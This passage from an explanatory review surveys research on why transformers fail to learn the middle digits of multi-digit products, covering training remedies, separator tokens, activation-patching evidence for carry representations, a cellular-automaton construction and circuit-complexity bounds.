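The errors occur almost entirely where the rows overlap. With units and ten-thousands, the leading-digit-first network was at least 85% accurate in every column except 4 and 5, where its accuracy was 29% and 40%. With units and tens, accuracy was between 20% and 45% in columns 1 to 5 and at least 94% everywhere else.

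The task is easier for the network when the two varying digits are at opposite ends of the factor than when they are next to each other, because fewer of their columns overlap. The difficulty evidently comes from combining two partial products in one column, not from the distance between the digits. Combining them also makes the carries larger, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of adding from the difficulty of carrying.

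Qiu and colleagues concluded that the network needs a better order for carries, more layers to store intermediate results, and an easier introduction to the task. They tested a remedy for each of these needs. The "simple examples" in the table are problems in which one digit of the second factor varies and the rest are zero.

| Changes to the one-layer network | Accuracy on 5×5 digits |
|---|---|
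| None | 0.0% |
| Units-first answers | 0.0% |
| More simple examples | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, units-first answers | 8.7% |
| More layers, more simple examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Another test varied the number of layers. All of its runs seem to include the simple examples, because the results for eight and twelve layers match the last two rows above.

| Layers | Leading digit first | Units first |
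|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

(If so, the 64.9% and 99.9% in the table of remedies come from networks of different depths. At equal depth, the units-first order still makes a large difference.)

These results support part of the argument that a network needs room to hold carries. One layer was never enough, and a four-layer network that wrote the units digit first did better than a twelve-layer network that wrote the leading digit first. Having digits already written in the answer apparently lets a network handle carries with fewer layers.

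But the largest improvement came from the training examples. The deep units-first network that scored 8.7% had the same kind of room for carries as the one that scored 99.9%, so lack of room can't explain its failure; it had not learned to use the room. Simple examples may help as the short products in MathGLM's training data do, by giving the network partial credit. Accuracy also fell when simple examples made up too large a share of the training data.

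As the paper describes it, the training was very short, at 2,000 batches of 64 problems, or 128,000 problems in all. Longer training might have raised the 8.7%. It's also surprisingly little training to reach 99.9%, but earlier work makes that result more believable. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a twelve-layer network for 300 epochs on 300,000 problems, many of them short. On five-digit factors it scored as follows.

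| Format | Accuracy on 5×5 digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% |
| Units-first answers | 2% |
| Zeros added so that all numbers have the same length | 59% |
| Both changes | 100% |

The added zeros put each digit in the same position whatever the length of the number, so what the network learns on short problems applies directly to long ones. With both changes and training on factors of up to fifteen digits, the network multiplied factors of up to twelve digits almost perfectly. This result from Shen and colleagues supports the idea that short problems help only if the network can connect them to longer ones.

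### The remedies as human strategies

In the 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues compare the remedies to strategies that help people learn arithmetic. Units-first answers correspond to calculating in a convenient order, and extra layers to greater mental capacity. They also had the network write out each row before the product. A one-layer network then scored 80.2%, and 99.6% if it also wrote the answer units-first. This fits the view that carries need a place to be held, because a network that stores its rows in the text doesn't need extra layers to hold them.

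Long division, by contrast, starts from the leading digit, and the units-first order lowered the deep network's accuracy on it from 65.1% to 30.1%. Reversing the digits evidently helps when it puts them in the order the calculation needs, not in arithmetic generally.

Two results conflict with the earlier paper. The 2026 table gives 99.9% for more layers with units-first answers and 79.1% for more layers alone, while the 2024 table gives 8.7% and 1.6%. Both newer figures are identical to the 2024 results for twelve layers, which seem to include extra simple examples. The 2026 networks probably had these examples too, although the table doesn't list them. It would therefore be risky to conclude from this table that units-first answers and more layers are enough.

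The comparison with people adds little to the explanation. Extra layers may resemble a better working memory, but the accuracy figures would be the same even if they didn't.

### A space between the digits

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, published in October 2026, tests whether carries need a place to be held by changing only how the numbers are written. Researchers at Sorbonne University trained a network with six layers, four attention heads and 4.8 million parameters on one million four-digit multiplications. The training examples contained only problems and answers, with no written steps at any stage. The answers had the leading digit first, which is the harder order for carries.

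Some numbers of carries are much rarer than others in random problems, so the researchers chose the training problems to make every possible number, from none to seven, appear often. They added zeros so that all factors had four digits and all products eight, and used two formats:

- compact: 0123*0456=00056088
- spaced: the same symbols with a space between them, where each space is a token of its own

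The compact network got 1% of products right. The best spaced network got 89%, and two others with different random seeds got 80% and 78%. The researchers trained the compact network for longer, but it never learned the middle digits. The spaced networks learned the digits from the outside in: columns 0 and 7, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and finally 3 and 4.

This is strong evidence that training on answers alone can find the middle digits of a four-digit product, since the spaced networks had neither a target for the column total nor a history of written steps.

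In the compact format, the model predicts each digit of the answer at the position of the previous digit, so the state there has to represent that digit and also work out the next. In the spaced format, the model predicts each digit at the position of a space, which has no value of its own to represent.

### The carry as an angle

The researchers then studied the internal states at these spaces using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Along these directions, the states at the prediction slot for a middle column form a ring.

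The states occupy only a short arc for problems without carries but go almost all the way round for problems with seven, because the variety of carries differs between the groups. If no column receives a carry, every carry-in is 0, whereas problems with many carries contain many different values, up to 30 in this dataset. Even in those problems, the states for the low columns form arcs or incomplete rings, because carries there can take only a few values.

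To find out what the position on the ring stands for, the researchers made a diffusion map of the slot for column 3, a plot that keeps near neighbours in the original state close together. After block 3 (the paper calls layers blocks and numbers them from 0 to 5), the points lie around the ring in order of their carry-in, so a point's angle indicates its carry-in. After block 5, the points are no longer ordered by carry-in but grouped by the digit that the network is about to write.

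This is what one would expect if the network holds the carry at the slot, adds it to the column sum, and keeps the last digit. The network also places the ten digits on a circle in its token embeddings, in order of value, which is a simpler arrangement than the pentagonal prism in the network trained with implicit chain of thought.

### Moving a carry between problems

A ring could be visible without affecting the answer, so the researchers tested its effect with activation patching. Two random problems differ in their column sums as well as their carries, which would make ordinary patching hard to interpret. The researchers therefore paired each problem with one whose column sum was as close as possible, and the sums were identical in 90 to 96% of cases.

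Suppose both problems have a column sum of 48 in column 3, but one has a carry-in of 10 and the other a carry-in of 5. The totals are then 58 and 53, so the answer digits are 8 and 3. The researchers copied the state at one position, after one block, from the problem with carry-in 5 into the problem with carry-in 10. If the network takes the carry from that state, the digit should change from 8 to 3. The results below give the share of problems in which the digit changed to the one implied by the new carry.

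| State replaced after | Effect at the prediction slot for column 3 |
|---|---|
| Blocks 0 and 1 | at most 0.11, as at other positions |
| Block 2 | 0.46 |
| Block 3 | 0.67 |
| Block 4 | 0.84 |

From block 2 onwards, replacing the state at any other position had almost no effect. After block 5, the slot's state alone determines the digit, so patching there must succeed and isn't evidence. Matching the problems was essential. In a test on column 4 with every block patched, an average state from unmatched problems produced the predicted digit only about 10% of the time, compared with 85 to 95% for an average from matched problems.

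The researchers also varied the difference between the two carries. If the source carry is smaller by 3, for example, the digit should go down by 3, wrapping from 0 to 9. In columns 1, 2, 3 and 7, the digit moved by the right amount in 95 to 100% of cases for every difference they tried. These rates are higher than the 84% above, possibly because this test measures the shift from the digit before the patch, so a digit that was already wrong can still shift by the right amount.

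Columns 4 to 6 behaved differently, and the digit often didn't shift by the full amount. For column 4, patching its own prediction slot had no effect up to block 3. Patching the slot for column 5 after blocks 2 and 3 did have an effect, of 0.36 to 0.39. After block 4, some of the effect appeared at column 4's own slot, at 0.15.

The researchers interpret this as a relay. The network writes the leading digit first, so it reaches column 5 before column 4. Column 5 depends on column 4's total, which includes the carry into column 4, so the network must already have that carry when it writes column 5. The slot for column 4 could then copy the carry from the slot for column 5 instead of computing it again.

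This explanation is plausible, but the effects are small, so no single position seems to hold most of the information that determines column 4's digit. The researchers also haven't identified the attention heads that would carry out the relay.

They point out a limitation that affects all the patching results. Because the two problems have the same column sum, the outcome would be the same whether the patched state contained the carry-in, the column total or the finished digit. Deliberately chosen unmatched column sums could settle this. Suppose the state comes from a problem with column sum 45 and carry-in 5, and goes into the one with column sum 48 and carry-in 10. If the slot holds only the carry-in, the network should output 3, because 48 + 5 = 53. If it holds the column total, the network should output 0, because 45 + 5 = 50. An unchanged 8 would mean that the network doesn't use the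 slot.

In the diffusion map, the points after block 3 line up by carry-in even though their column sums vary. This is some reason to favour the carry-in, at least after that block, but it is a correlation from one network.

### Errors of one

When the best networks get a digit wrong, it is mostly in column 3 or 4, and the digit is almost always off by one. Either a carry that is off by one or a small error in the digit's angle on its circle would cause this. The two are hard to tell apart because both can turn a 9 into a 0 as easily as a 4 into a 5.

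Another test would check whether the errors occur where the carry is just below the next whole number, as in 8331 × 5015, where the total before rounding is 49.965. The separator paper doesn't report such a test, and the corresponding test on the pretrained model Qwen3.5-2B found no such pattern.

Bolton and colleagues did find digits that were off by one in that model, but only in some columns. In the two highest columns they examined, the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one. In the tens column, the wrong digits were usually off by an even number. The wrong digit and the correct digit were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A carry that is off by one would instead turn an odd digit into an even one, or an even digit into an odd one.

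Even the errors in the high columns don't have to come from carries. The model's wrong answers were on average 1.1% away from the correct product, and a good estimate would often get a leading digit wrong by one too. The pattern in the tens column was also weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models that Bolton and colleagues tested.

### Why the spaces might help

The Sorbonne researchers suggest that spaces help because they give each digit a prediction slot used for nothing else, but they haven't tested this. They say the extra tokens might instead help by giving the network more positions at which to compute, or by making the columns easier to line up. To tell these explanations apart, they propose putting spaces only in the answer or only in the factors, and replacing the space with another filler token.

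A related experiment shows that extra positions can help with multiplication. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained networks with the GPT-2 Small architecture from scratch on ten million units-first problems and their answers. In ordinary training, an error at one digit also changes how the network computes its states at earlier positions, so the network can learn to prepare results there for later use. Wu and colleagues compared this with "myopic" training, which blocks that signal, so the network learns to compute at each position only what helps predict the next token.

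Both kinds of network got every four-digit by four-digit product right in the test. On four-digit by eight-digit products, the ordinary network still got 99% right, but the myopic one got only 26%. Preparing results early therefore matters more as the products get longer.

Wu and colleagues then padded factors of up to five digits with zeros, making them either five or ten digits long. The extra zeros contain no information about the problem, but the ordinary network did better with the longer version and got 99% of five-digit products right. The myopic network's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%. Extra positions therefore help if training lets the network do preparatory work there, and otherwise they reduce accuracy.

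Spaces could help in the same way. They nearly double the number of positions, and the space after each digit is trivial to predict, so the model can use the digit positions as well as the spaces for preparatory work. On this explanation, the benefit would come from the extra workspace in general, and storing each carry in its own slot would be only one way to use it.

Extra positions also have theoretical support. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that filler tokens allow transformers with a fixed number of layers to compute functions they otherwise can't. In the paper's experiments, a two-layer network learned to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones when it had filler tokens, and appeared unable to learn this without them. But the proof concerns inputs of increasing length, so it doesn't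 imply that a six-layer network needs spaces to multiply four-digit numbers.

A separate position for each carry can't be a general requirement for exact products, because other networks have managed without one. MathGLM-10M got 80% of four-digit products right while writing the leading digit first and using no separators. Shen and colleagues' network solved five-digit problems, and the spaces in its data were there only so that the tokenizer would give each digit its own token.

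The size of the effect in the separator experiment is also less certain than the jump from 1% to 89% suggests. The researchers trained three spaced networks but only one compact network, all of the same size and design. An unlucky start could in principle explain the 1%, although Bai and colleagues' answer-only networks, which also had no separators, failed at about the same rate. The researchers also didn't test the spaced format on ordinary random training problems, so it isn't known how much of the 89% depends on the balanced supply of carries.

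## Whether the dependency lies in multiplication or in how it is written down

Adding spaces doesn't change the arithmetic, but networks given spaced numbers learned far more of it, so some of the difficulty may not come from multiplication itself. Bai and colleagues treat the long-range dependency as part of the task. Zichao Wei disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of steps. Wei considers multiplication itself local because each step of the school method involves two digits and a carry.

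Wei calls a property of a task a mirage if it disappears under some other combination of written form and machine. The new combination must also have a simpler rule and work better on problems outside the training range. Without this second condition, every long-range dependency would be a mirage, because any computation can run as a series of local steps, as on a Turing machine.

### Multiplying 5 by 7 on a grid

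Wei's construction uses binary numbers, whose digits (bits) are 0 or 1. For two n-bit numbers, the grid has n columns and 2n rows. The cell in row i and column j starts with the partial product a_i × b_j, and the lower half starts empty. With the units first, 5 is 1, 0, 1 and 7 is 1, 1, 1, so the upper half of the grid looks like this:

| | b₀ = 1 | b₁ = 1 | b₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
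| a₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At every update, each value outside the leftmost column moves one cell down and one to the left. This keeps i + j the same, so each partial product reaches the leftmost column at its correct place in the answer. A cell in the leftmost column keeps its remainder on division by 2, passes half of the rest to the cell below, and adds what it receives. The leftmost column then changes as follows.

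| Updates | 1s | 2s | 4s | 8s | 16s | 32s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After two updates all the partial products have arrived, and the column of cells holds the column sums. The 2 in the fours place becomes a carry, which moves down one cell per update until it settles in the last place. The result is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35. Each cell's update depends only on the cell itself and its immediate neighbours.

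Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to learn this rule instead of programming it. The automaton is a small network with 321 parameters that computes every cell's new value in the same way, from the cell and its eight neighbours. After each update, the system rounds every cell to a whole number, which stops small errors from building up.

The automaton trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and learned the rule in about 15 seconds. It then solved every test problem, at lengths up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 decimal digits, per factor. All ten training runs with different random seeds succeeded. The tests used 200 random pairs per length up to 16 bits and only 50 above that, so they can't rule out rare errors.

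Longer numbers need more updates but create hardly any new local situations, which helps explain the jump from 6 bits to 4,096. Because the cells pass on carries at every update, no cell in the leftmost column ever holds more than 3, however long the numbers are, and 7 × 7 already produces a 3. A network that has learned the rule exactly is therefore unlikely to make mistakes on longer numbers.

Wei trained five other designs on the same grid in the same way: three small transformers with different ways of marking position, a sequence model called Mamba, and a simple network that processes each cell separately. According to Wei, all five learned to predict a single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it, and their accuracy fell to zero beyond the training lengths. He argues that the transformers failed because their attention weights depend on grid size, so a pattern learned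 on small grids fails on large ones.

The claim about the single update can't be right for all five networks. A cell's next value depends on its neighbours, and the last network doesn't receive their values as input. One of the transformers had no position marking, so unless its attention ran in only one direction, it couldn't distinguish a neighbouring cell from a distant one. Either the accuracy measure was lenient or some of these networks never learned the rule, in which case they didn't fail because they had to repeat it.

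### What the automaton receives that a language model doesn't

The grid supplies every partial product already computed and lined up, so only the addition remains. Gathering the right pairs of digits was a large part of the work for the network described in the last sections.

The automaton also receives each cell's parity, as a second input equal to 1 for even values and −1 for odd ones. With v for the value and p for the parity input, the carry is

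⌊v/2⌋ = v/2 − ¼ + p/4

For v = 3 this gives 1.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. The rounding down that makes carrying awkward is now a weighted sum.

The training signals also differed. Wei took grids at random stages of a calculation and trained the automaton to produce the next stage, so it received correct intermediate values throughout. Bai and colleagues' failing network was given only the answers. A fair comparison would require training the automaton on the final grid alone.

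The automaton also needs more updates as the numbers get longer. At 4,096 bits it needed 4,106 updates on a grid of more than 33 million cells, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

So the experiment shows that a model with a different design, inputs and training can multiply easily. It doesn't show which of these differences explains why a transformer fails on digit strings. Wei regards the written form and the model as inseparable and says that his comparison of designs isn't an ablation.

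The dispute is also partly about what "long-range" means. In Bai and colleagues' sense, the dependency is long-range because an answer digit needs every partial product up to its own column, even on the grid. For example, changing 5 × 7 to 4 × 7 alters only the units bit of the first factor, but the product drops from 35 to 28 and its top bit changes from 1 to 0. Wei doesn't count this as long-range because the influence travels one cell at a time.

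Wei's position has a good defense. Supplying the partial products in advance helps only a little, since multiplying two bits takes a single logical AND, and the other designs were given the same products and still failed. Binary isn't essential either. Wei tested only binary, but under the same rule in decimal, no cell would hold more than 99 and no carry would exceed 9, so the steps would stay local, though the rule would be harder to learn. The growing number of steps doesn't count against Wei, because he argues that a fixed number of steps is a feature of the transformer and not of multiplication.

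This reply shows that multiplication has a simple procedure, but it doesn't settle whether a transformer fails because its depth is fixed, because the digits are written in a line, or because training doesn't find a solution that its layers could carry out.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study fixed depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and the number of gates grows only polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) states that multiplying two numbers is in this class. It credits Hesse and colleagues with the stronger theorem that fixed depth is enough even to multiply n numbers together.

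This seems impossible if one thinks of a carry moving from column to column. But a circuit can find a digit without following the carries. *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication* (2020) describes the basic component, a two-layer circuit that reads off one bit of a weighted sum. It uses threshold gates, which test whether such a sum reaches a certain value. Here is how this could work for the 8s bit of 5 × 7:

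1. The product is 7 + 28, the sum of two shifted copies of 7. Anything worth 16 or more can't affect the 8s bit, so the circuit drops it, leaving 7 + 12 = 19.
2. Three gates test in parallel whether this sum is at least 8, at least 16 and at least 24. The results are 1, 1 and 0.
3. The 8s bit is the first result minus the second plus the third, which is 0.

That is correct, since 35 is 100011 in binary. For n-bit numbers, each bit of the answer needs roughly 2n such tests, and they can all run at once.

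The theorem rules out one explanation of the failure but doesn't prove that transformers can multiply. Under standard assumptions, everything a transformer computes without written steps is in TC⁰, but transformers may not be able to compute everything in TC⁰. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found transformers can express multiplication with unlimited numerical precision but not with a fixed number of bits per value.

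Without majority gates, however, fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomially many gates to multiply. Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) proved this in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, along with the same result for determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

Amiri and colleagues obtained a related limit for an idealised transformer. They proved that to compute the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers, it must write a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to N. The proof rests on these assumptions:

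- Each attention head looks at exactly one position, the one with the highest score. Real heads can blend several.
- The number of layers and heads stays fixed as N grows. The states may become wider, and there may even be a separate network for each N.
- The bound is for the worst case, so it doesn't rule out short chains on most problems.
- The network has to produce only the middle bit, without first writing the other bits of the answer.

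The proof works by fixing a well-chosen part of the input so that the attention heads attend to the fixed bits, and each internal state depends on only a few of the others. If the chain of thought is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer. But many input bits are still free, and they can change the middle bit of the product, so the network must be wrong on some inputs.

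Models usually write the whole product, so the earlier digits might serve as a chain of thought for the later ones. For this case Amiri and colleagues have only a conjecture, supported by numerical checks and stated for answers written with the leading bit first. The bound also implies nothing about any particular length, so it is compatible with GPT-2 Small multiplying nine-digit numbers directly and doesn't explain a failure at four digits.

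Amiri and colleagues' other argument bears more directly on training. The sensitivity of an output bit is the number of input bits that would change it if flipped one at a time. For bit k of a product, they found that the average sensitivity is about k or 2N − k, whichever is smaller, so it peaks in the middle. Earlier work by two of them showed that a transformer can represent such sensitive functions on long inputs only at very sharp minima of the loss, where a slight change in the weights ruins the result. This finding also applies to ordinary attention. Such sharp minima would make the middle digits hard to learn even where a solution exists. This fits the claim that training gets stuck, but doesn't require a local optimum.

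These results also help separate the effect of the layout from the effect of taking more steps, which Wei treats as one. Each partial product on his grid takes a single AND gate. If a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates could finish the multiplication from the grid, adding one layer would let it multiply from the original digits, which Furst and colleagues ruled out. The layout alone therefore doesn't help such circuits, and the automaton succeeds because it can take more steps. The layout still helps the automaton by making each step simple enough to carry out with 321 parameters.

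A better way of numbering the positions cannot remove the limit either, because Amiri and colleagues' bound holds for any position encoding. Their experiments with small, ordinary transformers are consistent with the bound. Without written steps, accuracy on 12-bit numbers fell in the middle of the product. With a chain of thought based on a fast multiplication method, whose length grows as N log N, accuracy was above 99.8% at every size from 8 to 16 bits.

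### Trained lengths and longer ones

Wei's comparison mixes two kinds of failure. His transformers failed on numbers longer than those in training, whereas Bai and colleagues' answer-only network failed on four-digit numbers after training only on four-digit numbers. Success on problems longer than any in training is called length generalisation, and a network can lack it completely while multiplying perfectly at the lengths it was trained on. Wei accepts that transformers have the capacity to learn multiplication at a fixed length.

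Much of the work on length generalisation has tried to give the network better information about each digit's place value. Ordinary position encodings count from the start of the text, so the units digit of the second factor gets a different position whenever the first factor changes length. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, instead numbered the digits within each number, starting from the units, so that digits with the same place value share a label. During training the count began at a random value, so the network learned to use high labels even from short numbers.

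Labelling digits this way worked well for addition, where digits with the same label belong in the same column. After training on numbers up to 20 digits long, the best networks reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. The labels suit multiplication less well, because the two digits being multiplied often have different labels, as in a₃b₀.

McLeish and colleagues got near-perfect accuracy on multiplications with factors of up to 15 digits, the longest in training. Their network ran a block of four layers four times, so its depth was fixed at sixteen layers. It read the digits in a line, and its training loss counted only the digits of the answer. This suggests that a line of digits and a fixed number of steps are not enough to cause the failure, at least up to 15 digits. The training data also included every combination of shorter factor lengths in equal shares, so the labels may not account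 for all of the accuracy.

The paper's introduction lists length generalisation in multiplication among its contributions, but the results it describes are only for trained lengths, up to 15 digits. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, write that nobody had yet achieved length generalisation in multiplication when both factors grow longer.

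The same group had already solved an easier version, in which the second factor has only two digits. In *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), they gave matching labels to digits of the same place value. After training on first factors of up to 40 digits, networks with at least two layers could handle first factors of 100 digits or more, while a one-layer network couldn't learn the training problems. With a two-digit second factor, each column has at most two partial products, so a longer first factor doesn't make any single digit much harder to compute.

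The middle columns contain more partial products as both factors get longer. To handle this, Cho and colleagues had the network write out each row and then a running sum, with three sets of labels to show which digits belong together. Each new token then depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, however long the factors are. This is similar to Wei's grid, except that the extra steps are written out as text.

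| System | Longest factors in training | At trained lengths | At longer lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's automaton | 6 bits each | 100% | 100% up to 4,096 bits |
| McLeish and colleagues, no written steps | 15 digits each | nearly 100% | no success described |
| Cho and colleagues, two-digit second factor | 40 and 2 digits | succeeds with two or more layers | succeeds at 100 and 2 digits |
| Cho and colleagues, no written steps | 10 digits each | fails | fails, except weakly when one factor is short |
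| Cho and colleagues, written steps and labels | 10 digits each | succeeds | at least 79% up to 20 and 15 digits |

When both factors grow, the two systems in the table that worked on numbers well beyond their training lengths take more steps. McLeish and colleagues' network needed no such extra steps at trained lengths. The wrong middle digits in a four-digit product are a failure at trained lengths, where a fixed number of layers can be enough.

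## What the successful remedies show about the cause

A two-layer network can multiply four-digit numbers exactly but fails when it trains on answers alone, so that training must lack something. Researchers disagree about what is missing. Bai and colleagues think it is a signal that leads the network to the long-range dependencies. Qiu and colleagues blame too little room for carries and too few easy examples. The Sorbonne researchers suggest in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* that each digit needs a prediction slot used for nothing else. Each group supplied what it thought was missing, and each remedy worked.

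| Study | What it added | Digits | Layers | Training problems | Answer order | Exact match before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Written steps, gradually deleted (ICoT) | 4×4 | 2 | 80,800, all 4×4 | units first | about 1%, 100% |
| Bai and colleagues | Column total as an extra target | 4×4 | 2 | as above | units first | about 1%, 99% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Layers, units-first answers, simple examples | 5×5 | 12 | 128,000, with extra problems in which one digit of the second factor varies | units first | 0.0%, 99.9% |
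| Shen and colleagues | Zeros to equalise lengths, units-first answers | 5×5 | 12 | 300,000, with lengths from 1 to 5 equally likely | units first | 1%, 100% |
| *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* | Spaces between symbols | 4×4 | 6 | 1 million, with every number of carries well represented | leading digit first | 1%, 89% (other seeds 80% and 78%) |

(The 128,000 is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 paper repeats the twelve-layer accuracies but gives 5,000 training batches instead of 2,000, which would make 320,000 problems.)

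### What the comparison rules out

Two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication with the right training, so the networks that failed at it weren't too small. Adding layers alone did little to help either Bai and colleagues' network or Qiu and colleagues'. Size may matter more under other conditions, since a pretrained GPT-2 with 24 layers did much better than one with 12.

Units-first order can't be the missing ingredient either. Bai and colleagues' failing network already used it, and the spaced network succeeded without it.

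The networks in the last three rows learned to multiply from problems and answers alone, so intermediate targets are not necessary, although the second row shows that they can be sufficient.

However, some of the answers in those three rows are also intermediate values in harder problems. One of Qiu and colleagues' simple examples could be 57,257 × 00002 = 114,514, which is also the first partial product in the long multiplication of 57,257 × 51,422. The network is therefore trained on whole partial products, but as separate problems.

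Carry-free problems do the same for column sums. In 1021 × 1022 = 1,043,462, no column carries, so every answer digit equals its column sum. Such problems are rare among random four-digit factors. Well under 1% of the products have no carries, and more than a third carry into all seven columns that can receive a carry. The Sorbonne researchers, however, say they balanced their training data because problems with many carries are rare in random samples. The balancing must therefore have added mostly easy problems, which makes the spaced network's training data more like Qiu and colleagues' than it first appears.

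The supply of easy problems may matter more than the supply of hard ones. Only about one in 25 of Shen and colleagues' training problems had two four-digit factors. That is some 12,000 problems, which the network saw 300 times each, or 3.6 million presentations. Bai and colleagues' answer-only network saw 80,800 such problems for up to 60 epochs, or 4.8 million presentations. Yet Shen and colleagues' network got practically every four-digit product right, while Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network got about 1%. Both had twelve layers, wrote the units first and received factors of equal length. The most obvious difference is the other 24 problems in every 25, most of which were easier. (It isn't the only one, because those problems also brought Shen and colleagues' total to 90 million presentations.)

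Training on easy problems isn't enough alone, though. The Sorbonne researchers' compact network and Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network both trained on them, and got 1% and 0% right. Shen and colleagues' network did too, but without the added zeros and the units-first order it got only 8% of four-digit products right.

One possible explanation for all five rows is that a network needs a way to learn multiplication in small steps, and a design and number format that let it use those steps on long problems. Gradual deletion of written steps, a target that rewards partial progress, and easy problems would provide the small steps. Layers, aligned digits and spaces would help the network use them on long problems.

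This inference draws on studies that differ in several ways at once, and it doesn't explain one large difference in their results. Shen and colleagues' network got 73% of four-digit products right with added zeros but the leading digit first, while the compact network got 1% with the same zeros and digit order. Shen and colleagues' network had twice as many layers, about 25 times as many parameters and a different mix of problems, and any of these could be the reason. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also varies sixfold across the table's studies, from 0.00005 for Bai and colleagues to 0.0003 for the Sorbonne networks.

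Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. The column total accounted for the improvement in Bai and colleagues' network, and spaces accounted for it in the Sorbonne network, though the number of runs was small. But each result shows only that the addition helped under that study's conditions, not that every failing network lacks the same thing.

### Why the outer digits come first

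The networks' orders differ, but in all of them the outer digits of the product come first and the middle digits last. The table below compares several ways of counting a digit's difficulty with the spaced network's order, which was the most regular. In each cell, the first entry is for the lower column.

| Columns, in the order learned | 0 and 7 | 1 and 6 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
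| Partial products in the column itself | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Partial products that can affect the digit | 1, 16 | 3, 16 | 6, 15 | 10, 13 |
| Leading or final digits of each factor that usually settle it | 1, 1–2 | 2, 2–3 | 3, 3–4 | 4, 4 |

Bai and colleagues' dependency count, in the second row, fits the lower half of the product but is backwards for the upper half. The third row fits best, and it matches Deng and colleagues' view that a network first learns rules that need few digits.

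Bai and colleagues' network with the column-total target is a less clear case, since it learned column 5 last. It writes the units first, so its difficulties may lie in higher-value digits than those of a network that writes the leading digit first.

Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shattered Compositionality* that training first fits the strongest correlations in the data, and that the network can learn other skills only after it has absorbed those correlations. On this account, the procedure that people use has no special influence on the order in which the network learns skills.

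In the multiplication experiment, a six-layer network with 10.6 million parameters trained on 100,000 problems that each multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, as in 345,901 × 8 = 2,767,208. It learned the digits of the product from both ends at once, from the 41st digit down and from the units digit up. The same pattern appeared whether the network wrote the units digit first, the leading digit first, or the digits in either of two scrambled orders. It also appeared with factors of up to 50 digits.

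Every column here has at most one partial product, so the middle columns have no more to add up than the others. The number of partial products in a column therefore doesn't explain why the middle is slow.

The progress from the highest digits down may partly reflect the scoring. Zhao and colleagues padded all answers with zeros to the same width before comparing digits. If the test problems had the same mix of lengths as the training problems, about 98% of them had a zero in the 41st place. A network that had only learned to stop at the right length would score about 98% on that digit. The padding can't explain the early success with the units digit, because every product has one.

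### Measuring the correlations

To measure how strongly a digit X of the problem is linked to a digit Y of the answer, Zhao and colleagues used mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and p is how often a value or pair occurs. The result is zero when knowing X doesn't help predict Y. A conditional version measures the link between X and Y among problems where a third quantity, such as a carry, has the same value.

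Addition shows why the condition matters. If a column adds two random digits and one of them is 1, every last digit of the sum is equally likely. But if the column is also known to carry, the other digit must be 9 and the last digit must be 0 (ignoring any carry-in). In Zhao and colleagues' four-number sums, the thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column. A network that has learned the thousands digit can therefore begin to learn how the hundreds digit depends on the digits being added, and so on for the lower digits.

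Predicting a product's units digit doesn't require such help. If one factor ends in 5, the product ends in 0 or 5, regardless of carries elsewhere. This probably explains why Zhao and colleagues' networks learned products from both ends but sums mostly from the top.

They computed the same measure for the network by replacing the true answer digits with the probabilities it predicted. In multiplication, the network's values approached the data's values first near both ends of the product, and the main drops in the loss happened at the same times. This check seems to leave out problems too short to have the digit in question, so it supports the two-way order while avoiding the scoring problem.

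The match is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks. A network that predicts a digit correctly must reproduce that digit's correlations with the problem, however it learned them, so its mutual information would rise to the value in the data whichever explanation is correct.

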